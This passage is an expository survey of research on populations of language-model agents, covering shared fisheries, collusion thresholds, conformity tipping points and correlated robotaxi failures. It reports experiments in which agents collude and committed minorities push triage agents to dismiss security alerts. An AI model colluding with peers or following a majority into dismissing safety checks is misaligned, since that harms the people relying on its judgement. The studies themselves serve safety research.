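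Different incentives change the shape of the curve as well as the limit. In the example, the resource declines smoothly from 11% of its maximum with no irresponsible users to zero at G = 0.5. If low consumers instead did 2 points better when dealing with each other, the resource would survive up to G = 0.75, declining from 23% to 17% before dropping to zero. It would withstand a larger share of irresponsible users, but its decline would give less warning of the collapse.

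Vahmian and Paarporn also let each greedy group choose how much to extract. If the responsible population rewards restraint among its own low consumers, the resource can survive in equilibrium with any number of greedy groups, because none of them gains by destroying it. As the number of greedy groups grows, their total extraction approaches θ and x approaches 1, so nearly every member of the responsible population holds back to supply them, and both the cooperation and the exploitation are stable. This result assumes that the groups can see one another's extraction. Without a cap on extraction, the model also has equilibria in which the resource is destroyed and no single group could save it.

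### Five agents and a lake

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language models can share a fishery. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the maximum, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. If the lake starts full, all five agents can take 10 tons each per month indefinitely.

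*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments and added mixed groups. Five copies of DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full 12 months, while five copies of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each and emptied the lake immediately.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average months survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 |
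| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

The fishery could withstand one over-fisher in a group of five, but not three. With two over-fishers, it lasted 3, 4 and 12 months in three runs. The share of over-fishers in a group of five can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, so these results are as consistent with a steep decline as with a sudden drop.

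The over-fishers usually agreed to take less after the first month's discussion, but the damage might already have been done. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the other four take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 80. If all five then take 10 tons a month, it recovers to 60, then to 20, and runs out in the fourth month. To prevent this, the group has to fish less than its original fair share until the stock is back. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger models did cut back when necessary, but four copies of GPT-4 Turbo with one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months on average, so their cuts were evidently too small or too late. The share of cooperative agents was 80%, the same as in the DeepSeek group that survived.

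The over-fishing was not necessarily selfish, either. When a sentence in the instructions stated how much the group could take before next month's stock would shrink, five copies of GPT-4o-mini also lasted all 12 months. At least some of the apparent threshold therefore arose because the agents had not worked out the consequences of their fishing.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a similar result. In each group, four copies of the same small model drew on a shared energy reserve. They were instructed to maintain their own supply and could not communicate. With all three models tested, the group preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum renewal rate, and drained it when demand was 10% or 20% higher. Yet the agents could reduce their demand, and the researchers calculated that even purely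 self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. Adding more copies of such a short-sighted agent raises the share of similar agents without making the group more restrained.

### Altruists who starve

Agents can also cooperate too much. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated fishing societies of agents that must eat to survive. The agents could see how others fared, give up some of their own payoff to punish them, and vote on a common rule, but nobody told them how catches affected later results. Each society began with all altruistic agents, all selfish agents, or half of each.

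With agents that followed fixed formulas, altruistic societies lasted longest when fish reproduced slowly, while mixed societies lasted longest when fish reproduced quickly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that variety helped the mixed societies find a good rule. With language models, mixed societies had no consistent advantage. In the rich environment, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic ones sometimes caught too little and starved. This is partly because a society's survival time ended as soon as one member starved, even if the lake was full.

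The initial share of altruists affected survival time less than the choice of model did. In the rich environment, differences between the seven models accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the share of altruists accounted for 2%. In the harsh environment, the overall effect of the share was too small to distinguish from chance, although it differed between models.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Societies that could vote on a rule but not see how successful others were lasted 27.1 rounds on average. Those that could see others' success but not vote lasted 17.6 rounds, hardly longer than the 16.2 for societies that could do neither. Agents that copy whoever is doing well at the moment may copy over-fishing, because its harm comes later and falls on everyone.

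### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups by having models write strategies in advance as short programs. They asked small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for either collective or selfish strategies. For each of three games, they collected 512 programs of each kind from each model, then played them against one another in groups of up to 256 for 20 rounds.

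In the public goods game, every agent has one unit per round to keep or contribute. Contributions double, and the whole group shares the proceeds equally. An agent gets back half of its own contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. For the Claude and GPT strategies, total welfare collapsed when around 40% of strategies were collective. Welfare for the Gemini strategies held up even when all of them were selfish, because Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated more.

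Much of the collapse came from cooperators that stopped contributing. Many collective programs contribute only if enough others did in the last round, so below some share they stop, which can make others stop too. If the programs required fewer others to contribute, cooperation would presumably collapse at a lower share, so the 40% is a property of these strategies and not of the game.

In another game, a disaster happens unless at least half the group contributes. Welfare was highest when about half the strategies were collective. It fell at higher shares because the extra contributors gave up a unit without being needed to avert the disaster. This reduced efficiency but not safety, since the group still averted the disaster.

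Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change their agent's model and attitude. Each user compared results with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The table shows the final populations, with welfare scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
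| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups probably did better because collective agents sometimes end up together by chance. If half of all users choose collective agents, one in sixteen groups of four consists only of such agents. These groups do very well, which gives other users a reason to copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists only of collective agents.

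### Collusion has a threshold too

The same incentives can also keep a group breaking the rules. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), eight copies of a small Qwen model decided over three rounds whether to collude, and each saw what all the others had done. In one version, colluding multiplies an agent's capital by 1.2 if enough agents join in and by 0.8 if too few do, while an agent that stays out keeps what it has. Colluding therefore pays on average if the chance that enough agents join in is above one half.

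Suppose collusion among eight agents succeeds only if at least four take part. An agent that joins needs at least three of the other seven to join too, and the chance of that passes one half when each of them colludes with a probability of about 36%. This threshold is 9% if success takes two colluders, 64% if it takes six, and 91% if it takes all eight. An agent does better to stay out below the threshold and to join above it, so the share of colluders moves further from the threshold in either case.

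The experiment followed this pattern. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion lowered the initial rate to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another, but the rate climbed again over the rounds. When collusion needed six or eight agents, the rate fell, often almost to zero. In one group trained with the more effective method, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, and some gave the earlier success as their reason.

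If each of eight agents independently has a 35.7% chance of colluding, there is about a 31% chance that at least four will collude in the first round. So even when training makes each agent fairly reluctant to collude, many groups can still tip into collusion by chance. However, three rounds are too few to show that collusion would last. Collusion also harms nobody in the game, so agents that joined may have seen it simply as successful teamwork. They may also have followed the majority regardless of the payoff.

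### Agents with fixed values

An agent with fixed values doesn't cooperate for the payoff. If it refuses to break a safety rule whatever others do, its own conduct doesn't depend on the share of them that cooperate. But showing that its values are fixed takes evidence, and the training against collusion shows that a lower rate of misconduct at the start is not enough.

But users and developers decide which agents remain in use, and they may care about payoffs even if the agent does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a share p of agents always cooperate and the rest always defect, a cooperator averages 3p per round and a defector averages 5p + (1 − p). The cooperator earns 1 + p less, so it trails at every share, and the gap is widest when nearly everyone cooperates. An agent with fixed values cooperates whether or not the share of cooperators reaches a threshold, but no share is high enough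 for it to win customers who look only at results.

The simulated users in Willis and colleagues' study illustrate this kind of selection. The pressure to copy higher earners was not extreme, since a user copied someone with equal earnings half the time and someone with the largest possible lead 73% of the time. Even so, most users in the larger groups ended up with selfish agents, and nearly everyone was worse off than if all had cooperated.

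That result is more a warning than a forecast, because the simulation left out loyalty, the cost of switching and any reason to choose an agent other than its earnings. Its outcomes were also sensitive to the strength of selection. Real customers may avoid an agent that could get them into legal trouble. A well-behaved agent can also limit its losses, without breaking any rule, by refusing to deal again with a partner that has cheated it. This doesn't help when everyone shares a resource, such as a lake.

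Penalties can remove the disadvantage of cooperating. In the example, a defector never leads by more than 2 points per round, so an expected penalty above 2 points for each defection makes constant cooperation the better strategy whatever share of the other agents cooperates. If inspectors catch only one defection in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 points. The penalties also have to continue. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment halfway through their simulations with formula-based agents, cooperation soon collapsed.

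## Conformity and committed minorities among language-model agents

Agents copy one another partly because of payoffs and penalties, but language models also often adopt an opinion simply because most other agents hold it. When agents conform in this way, a few committed agents that never change their choice can sometimes lead all the others to adopt it. Researchers have measured how many committed members this takes, first in groups of people and then in groups of language models.

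### A quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

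In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the other members were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

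The researchers had predicted such a threshold using a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in the encounters they remember. Suppose a quarter of a person's encounters are with confederates and everyone else still uses the old name. The chance of having heard the new name in most remembered encounters is about 10% for someone who remembers five and 1.4% for someone who remembers twelve. Anyone who has heard it that often will switch for a while, which exposes others to the new name. Above the critical share, people switch to the new name faster than they switch back. The participants behaved as if they remembered about twelve encounters, for which the model gives a threshold of 24.3%. Shorter memories would lower the threshold, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal.

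### Strong and weak conventions

Ashery and colleagues had language models play much the same game. Each agent's prompt listed its last few encounters, and the agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt contained no information about a wider population, but groups of 24 agents still settled on a shared name, usually within 15 rounds.

The critical minority ranged from 2% to 67% partly because some names were easier to establish than others. This could happen even when the agents had no initial preference. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B choosing between the names Q and M first picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. But an agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the names swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences build up over many encounters and favour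 M. A group of Llama 3.1 70B agents that had settled on Q drifted to M without any committed agents.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured how large a committed group must be to replace one word with another, for every pair among eight words for emotions. In large populations of a DeepSeek model, a group of 3% was enough for one replacement, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. One word gave way to a rival spontaneously, and no committed group could bring it back. These figures come from a mathematical model that the researchers checked against simulations. A smaller committed group can sometimes reach a difficult target by first moving the population to an intermediate convention.

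A model therefore has no single threshold that a developer could measure once and rely on. Suppose a population of agents has a convention of asking a person before deleting files. It might keep that convention when a large minority deletes files immediately, but abandon it when a small minority asks another agent instead. A developer who tested only the first case would learn little about the second.

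### Who the committed agents talk to

Agents in these experiments could meet any other agent, but in most real systems some agents have many more contacts than others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 10,000 agents on networks, using choice rules extracted from four language models. On the most unequal network, the median critical share was about 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they had the fewest.

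The outcome apparently depends on the committed agents' share of conversations, which would explain these three figures. In the simulation, an agent with ten times as many connections takes part in ten times as many conversations. Based on the published figures on connections, the best-connected 3% of agents fill roughly 16% of the places in all conversations, and so do the least-connected 35%. The committed agents' share of the population predicts the outcome only if all agents talk equally often.

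Passaro and colleagues conclude that experiments in which any two agents can meet may overstate how robust a population is. Phi-4 populations typically needed 28.8% committed agents to overturn the stronger of two conventions when any two agents could meet, but only 12.8% when each agent had four fixed partners. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, as its threshold rose from 23.7% to 30.7%.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

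In the naming games, agents score points for agreeing. De Marzo and colleagues removed both that incentive and the agents' memories. At each step, one agent saw a list of every other agent's current opinion and had to reply with the one it wanted to support. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from pizza versus pasta to open versus closed borders, mostly in groups of 50 agents.

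Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the fraction of agents that hold A minus the fraction that hold B. It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to 1, when everyone holds A. The probability that an agent chooses A closely followed

P(m) = ½(tanh[β(m + h)] + 1),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number h is the agent's own bias, with positive values favouring A. A bias of 0.2 has the same effect as five of the 50 agents switching from B to A. The number β measures the pull of the majority.

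Suppose 30 of the 50 agents hold A, so m is 0.2, and the agents have no bias. If β is 1, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, about as often as if it copied a random agent. If β is 2, it chooses A 69% of the time. Once 69% of the group holds A, that probability rises to 82%, so the majority keeps growing.

### How a group gets trapped

If β is large enough, a group can get stuck with the opinion that its members are biased against. Suppose the bias h favours A but most agents currently hold B, and write s for the size of that majority, so m = −s. On average the group stays where it is if the agents' choices reproduce the current m, which means

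m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Substituting −s for m and rearranging gives

h = s − (1/β) artanh(s),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The right-hand side is the bias that a majority of size s exactly balances. Its slope is 1 − 1/[β(1 − s²)], which is zero when s = √(1 − 1/β). Putting that value back gives the largest bias that any majority can balance, so a group can be trapped only if

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh√(1 − 1/β).

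This requires β to be greater than 1. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

With β = 2 and a bias of 0.2, a group that starts evenly divided moves to A, which the bias favors. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with B, the group settles with about 94% holding B. With a bias of 0.3, the group moves to A from any starting point. In a finite group, chance can eventually move the agents out of a trapped state, but that may take a very long time.

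Committed agents can push a group into the trap, because the others see their opinions too. Solving the same equation with committed agents included, for β = 2 and h = 0.2, shows that 20 of them (29% of the total) could move 50 ordinary agents from A to B. The group would stay at B after they left, but three agents committed to A could then bring it back. Each move requires a minimum number of committed agents, and that number is much lower for the return because the ordinary agents are biased toward A.

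In the experiment where 35 committed agents permanently shifted 50 ordinary agents, the ordinary agents were copies of Gemma 3 27B and the question was about gender. A group of 225 committed agents had no lasting effect on the same model's preference for renewable energy. The formula accounts for the difference, because the model's bias was below the limit on the gender question and above it on the energy question.

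The formula also predicted fairly well which groups would stay trapped when the researchers started them with 95% of agents against their bias. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Rewording the prompt preserved the S-shaped rule but changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the limit, so these percentages depend on the prompt as well as the model.

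### Forecasting an attack from ordinary behaviour

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani tried to predict, before adding any committed agents, how far such agents would shift a population. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B met in random pairs and chose whether to escalate a security alert or dismiss it. As in the naming games, each agent earned 100 points for matching its partner, lost 50 for differing, and remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with committed ones that always chose to dismiss.

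The forecast used only those first 15 rounds. For each number of dismissals in an agent's memory, from none to five, the researchers measured how likely the agent was to dismiss next. They then looked for a dismissal rate that, once reached, would stay the same. With four committed agents, for example, that rate is 65.4%. If the eight ordinary agents dismiss that often and the four committed agents always do, about 77% of the choices in an agent's memory are dismissals, and agents with such memories dismiss 65.4% of the time.

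| Committed agents out of 12 | Predicted dismissal by the others | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The errors are small, but the results also span a narrow range. Predicting 0.65 every time would also have met the researchers' target of coming within 0.05, although the average error would have been five times as large. In later tests with up to 48 agents, the forecasts again came within 0.05 but were usually slightly too high. Forecasts based on questioning one agent with invented histories, instead of watching the agents interact, did worse on this alert. They overestimated ordinary dismissal in the group by 18 percentage points.

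The ordinary agents' average rate of dismissing the alert rose gradually over the whole range of committed shares, with no sign of a jump. In separate runs, they dismissed it 53% of the time with no committed agents and 69% when half the population was committed.

Individual runs fluctuated around that average. The researchers called a population captured if at least 75% of its ordinary agents dismissed the alert in three consecutive rounds. All eight runs with six committed agents met this criterion within 60 rounds, but so did one of the eight runs with no committed agents. A brief period of widespread dismissal is therefore weak evidence that a population has tipped.

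Average dismissal also recovered after the committed agents were gone. In one test, the researchers replaced six committed agents with fresh ordinary ones after 5 or 30 rounds. Dismissal returned to about 53% in both cases, close to its level before the attack. In another test, they removed the committed agents without replacing them. All four populations left the captured state within nine rounds, but each met the definition of capture again about 50 rounds into the recovery.

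### Why one group stayed changed and the other recovered

Whether a population can get stuck depends on how strongly agents respond to one another. In the triage task, if the rate of dismissal rises by 10 percentage points, the agents' response adds about 4.7 points, then 2.2, and so on in shrinking steps, so the effect fades once the committed agents leave. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, with an evenly divided group, no bias and β = 2, a rise of 10 points adds nearly 20 more, and the change reinforces itself. A population can have a second stable state only if, at some starting level, a small rise leads agents to add a further rise larger than the first.

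The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect the response.

| | De Marzo and colleagues | *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | Which of two opinions to support | Whether to escalate or dismiss an alert, given evidence |
| What an agent sees | Every other agent's current opinion | Its last five encounters |
| Reward for agreeing | None | 100 points, or −50 for differing |
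| Model | Gemma 3 27B in the case that stuck | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Randomness setting | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The reward does not explain the result, because the agents that recovered were the ones with a reason to agree. A short memory is not enough to prevent tipping either. The Llama 3.1 70B agents in the naming game also remembered five encounters and had the same rewards, yet committed agents overturned their conventions. Flint and colleagues report that in similar games the committed group can often leave once a change is under way, and the remaining agents complete it.

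The choice of model is a more likely explanation. De Marzo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that it followed majorities less strongly than the larger models. On the gender question on which Gemma got stuck, Llama returned to its default from every starting point.

The task probably matters too. An agent choosing between two letters has nothing to weigh against the majority, while a triage agent rereads the evidence before each decision. An agent had a 21% chance of dismissing a similar alert if it remembered no dismissals, and only a 66% chance if it remembered five. Running Gemma 3 27B on the triage task and Llama 3.1 8B on the naming game would help separate the two explanations.

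The evidence for a single stable state is also inconclusive. Magistrali and Shani estimated that the response was at most 0.90, but the margin of error runs from 0.78 to 1.02. When they recalculated it for the lower randomness setting that De Marzo and colleagues used, the upper limit rose to 1.19. This removes the argument that no second state can exist at that setting, though it doesn't show that one does. The researchers also tried to include Qwen, Phi and Gemma models, but when alone, these models either always or never dismissed the same alert, for most alerts. Such agents might ignore their peers or switch abruptly, and the tests could not show which.

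### What "misaligned" means here

Neither paper's main experiment shows agents abandoning a clear safety rule, although both titles use the word "misaligned". De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split. By that definition, a group that usually prefers cats is misaligned if it ends up preferring dogs. The default opinion need not be the right one, so the same process could also move a group away from a harmful default. The agents also only stated opinions, which had no consequences for anyone.

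In the triage experiment, dismissing the main alert may have been correct. The data transfer went to an approved backup company, its size and timing matched earlier backups, and a missing record had since arrived. The researchers deliberately chose a borderline case and say that dismissal was not objectively unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that committed agents can sway a close judgement.

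Factual claims provide a clearer standard, because a group that believes a false claim is wrong whatever its default. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then used the results to simulate 10,000 agents. With four of the models, the population became confident of false claims, and how the agents were connected made almost no difference. Each exchange tended to raise the agents' average confidence slightly, and the increases added up. If each round of exchanges added one percentage point, a population that started at 10% confidence would approach certainty after 90 rounds. This failure doesn't require a committed minority, so keeping bad agents out would not prevent it.

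A population can also agree without its members influencing each other, because copies of a model tend to give the same answer anyway. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real* (2026) proposes testing for this by changing a neighbour's answer and measuring how far the agent's own answer shifts towards it. If it doesn't shift, committed agents can't change the agent's answer, however large their share.

### Firm safety rules

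Magistrali and Shani ran one test with a firm rule. Under the prompt, agents had to keep an alert open if any required audit record was missing, and one was missing. Agents dismissed the alert less than 0.2% of the time when alone and about 1.1% of the time in an ordinary group. When half the population was committed to dismissing it but gave no reasons, the other agents' dismissal rate stayed at 1.1%. That rate rose to 4.9% when the committed agents also gave a persuasive argument.

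The same share of committed agents had raised dismissal of the borderline alert by about 16 percentage points, so a clear rule made these agents far less dependent on their neighbours. Forecasts made by questioning a lone agent were also accurate here, at least when the attackers gave no reasons. But at a 4.9% rate of wrong dismissal, an agent that handles 20 such alerts has a 63% chance of wrongly dismissing at least one. The result also comes from one small model, with four runs for each type of attack.

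Other experiments suggest that models often resist peers who are plainly wrong. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average, and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned step by step first. Without reasoning, they were more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group (16.7% of the time) than one from another group (7.6%). The models in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments did little or no reasoning, so their groups may have been more conformist than groups of agents that think before acting.

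In safety judgements, the direction of the pressure can matter even more. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six models whether content was harmful and showed them the opinions of six invented peers. When the peers disagreed with a model, it switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. On harmless content, the effect grew steadily with the number of peers who called it unsafe, with no sudden change when they became a majority. Pressure to break a rule may therefore work less well than pressure to be too cautious. However, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, readily followed peers in both directions.

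De Marzo and colleagues' formula suggests a first test for a firm rule that needs only one agent. If A stands for keeping the rule, a population in which every other agent breaks it has m = −1. An agent that is shown this population and still keeps the rule more than half the time must have a bias h greater than 1. The largest bias that a majority can overcome is always less than 1, so the formula implies that a group of such agents cannot get trapped in breaking the rule. On average, the models that Soffer and colleagues tested would pass the equivalent test for factual questions, but Qwen2.5-7B might fail one for safety judgements. Failing would not prove that a trap exists, since a bias somewhat below 1 can still be enough to prevent one.

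The formula counts only opinions, but arguments swayed the triage agents when numbers alone did not. A full test would therefore need a population of agents working on a task with a written rule that they can break, not just express views about. To test for hysteresis, researchers would add committed rule-breakers, some silent and some persuasive, and then remove them. If violations among the remaining agents stayed higher than before, that would show that a firm rule can fail in the way that opinions did.

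## When more similar agents make things worse

Conformity can spread one agent's choice through a population, but copies of a model often make the same choice without any contact. The same fault can then stop all of them at once, or they can all head for the same charging station. Adding well-behaved agents, whether or not they are copies, can also make things worse if people learn that the agents always give way and start taking advantage of them.

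### A hundred agents that fail together

Suppose each of a hundred agents fails on 1% of days. On average, one agent fails per day, whether the agents fail independently or always on the same days. But if they always fail on the same days, all hundred fail together on 1% of days, which would almost never happen if they failed independently.

| | Independent failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
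| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

If every failure does the same amount of damage, correlation doesn't change the average damage. If a single failure can cause disaster, as when any agent could leak a shared password, correlated agents are safer, with a 1% chance of disaster instead of 63%. Correlation is dangerous when a few failures are manageable but many are not. For example, a city can tow away ten stalled cars in an evening, but perhaps not a hundred.

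This can produce a threshold in the share of copies. Suppose a city can handle 30 stalled cars, and some of its hundred automated cars are copies that always fail together while the rest fail independently. With 25 copies, more than 30 cars stall on about one day in a million. With 31 copies, it happens on one day in a hundred. The city's capacity sets this threshold, which is a limit on the number of copies. If the city had a thousand automated cars but could still handle only 30 stalled ones, about ten of the other cars would stall on an average day. That would leave room for only about 20 copies, or 2% of the cars.

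If the hundred cars were split equally among four suppliers whose fleets failed independently, stoppages would be more frequent but smaller. At least one fleet would stop on 3.9% of days, but two or more would stop together on only 0.06%. With one supplier for all hundred cars, a stoppage would overwhelm the city on 1% of days.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for an answer.

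Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to its assistants rose far above normal, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Over the whole period it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car then drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

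These figures probably overstate how many stops the dark signals caused. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some of the stops did serious harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo blocked its route. City records show 42 incidents involving automated cars, up from six the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

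Asking a remote assistant for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but during the power cut hundreds of cars had the same reason to ask. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had only about 70 assistants to answer. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

Suppose all 70 assistants were available and each car needed six minutes of help per hour. The assistants could then serve 700 cars. A fleet of 600 would have no lasting queue. With 800 cars, the backlog would grow by 600 minutes every hour, so if requests kept coming at the same rate, a car would wait about 9 minutes after one hour and 17 minutes after two. This threshold depends on the number of cars per assistant and would be the same whether Waymos were 1% or 50% of the traffic, although a larger share of stalled cars would obstruct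 everyone else more.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might need to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes should help in the next power cut, but copies can share many other weaknesses. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service again in November 2026 because several cars could not get through flooded streets. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on 31 March 2026 in what the police called a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026), and some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The Wuhan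 case looks closer to perfect correlation than the San Francisco power cut, because the Wuhan cars froze at the same time, while the San Francisco cars stalled one by one as the queue grew.

### Different makers, similar mistakes

Buying agents from several makers helps only if the agents fail on different occasions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions about events. Although three companies developed these models, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible reasons.

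Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will usually surprise the others too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more often than chance would suggest just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones wrong, or 25% overall. If the models' errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 6.25% of them. But if their errors are independent only within each half, both are wrong on 10.25%.

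That is a good reason not to attribute all of the models' agreement to their similarity, but it doesn't make a second model a better backup. Whatever the explanation, the backup fails more often than expected when the first model fails. Someone buying a backup needs to know how often both models fail in the conditions they will meet.

The market may not produce enough variety by itself either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites 2021 work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it while the correlated mistakes leave society worse off. Each buyer has a reason to choose the most reliable model, and if they all choose the same one, none bears the full harm of the failures they share.

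### Seven agents and two chargers

Copies can also cause trouble when nothing has failed. If seven electric cars run the same software and all learn of two free chargers, they may all drive there. Each makes a reasonable choice, but five of them find no free charger.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested a mixture of models as a remedy, using seven agents that ran six small language models. In each round, an agent either tried to use a shared resource or held back. The resource was overloaded whenever more than C agents tried to use it, with C between 1 and 6. No agent knew C or the number of other agents. Each model received the number of agents that had tried in recent rounds and forecast the next number. Its agent then tended either to follow that forecast or to go against it, and in some versions this tendency changed with experience.

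When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, mixed agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest baseline did, but with more room they almost never overloaded it. In one version, agents could also form groups, and they typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three acting together overloads a resource with two places on its own but fits easily into one with four. When the resource had a single place, agents in this version overloaded it 91.5% of the time.

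Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars should give them all identical, cheap software if it has two charging stations, and invest in diverse models that learn if it has five. The first recommendation depends on an unusual baseline. Each "identical" agent independently tries to use the resource with probability C/7, where C is the capacity. Someone has to know the capacity and the number of agents to set that probability, and choosing independently prevents the agents from acting together as real copies might.

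With two places, these coin-flippers overload the resource in 32% of rounds, and in two thirds of those rounds only one agent too many turns up. If all seven instead followed a single coin with the same odds, they would overload the resource slightly less often, in 29% of rounds. But all seven would turn up in each of those rounds, and nobody would use the resource in the other 71%. Counting overloads while ignoring their size would make the single coin look better.

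Identical agents that learned from experience did worst under scarcity, worse even than mixed agents that learned, so the experiment does not show that copies handle scarcity better than a mixture. It does show that a mixture can do worse than agents choosing at random, which means diversity does not always prevent crowding. A more reliable remedy is to let copies randomise separately, with the right odds, or reserve places in advance. Computers on a shared network similarly wait for random times before resending data that collided.

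The models in this experiment were tiny, because Johnson was studying devices that must work without an internet connection. But Johnson cites another experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game, and the more capable models did worse. Nobody has yet tested large mixed populations in this game.

### More copies at the same share

Ten copies of a model among a hundred agents and a hundred copies among a thousand are both 10% shares, but the larger group may behave differently just because of its size. Experiments with groups made up entirely of one model isolate the effect of size, since the number of copies varies while their share stays at 100%.

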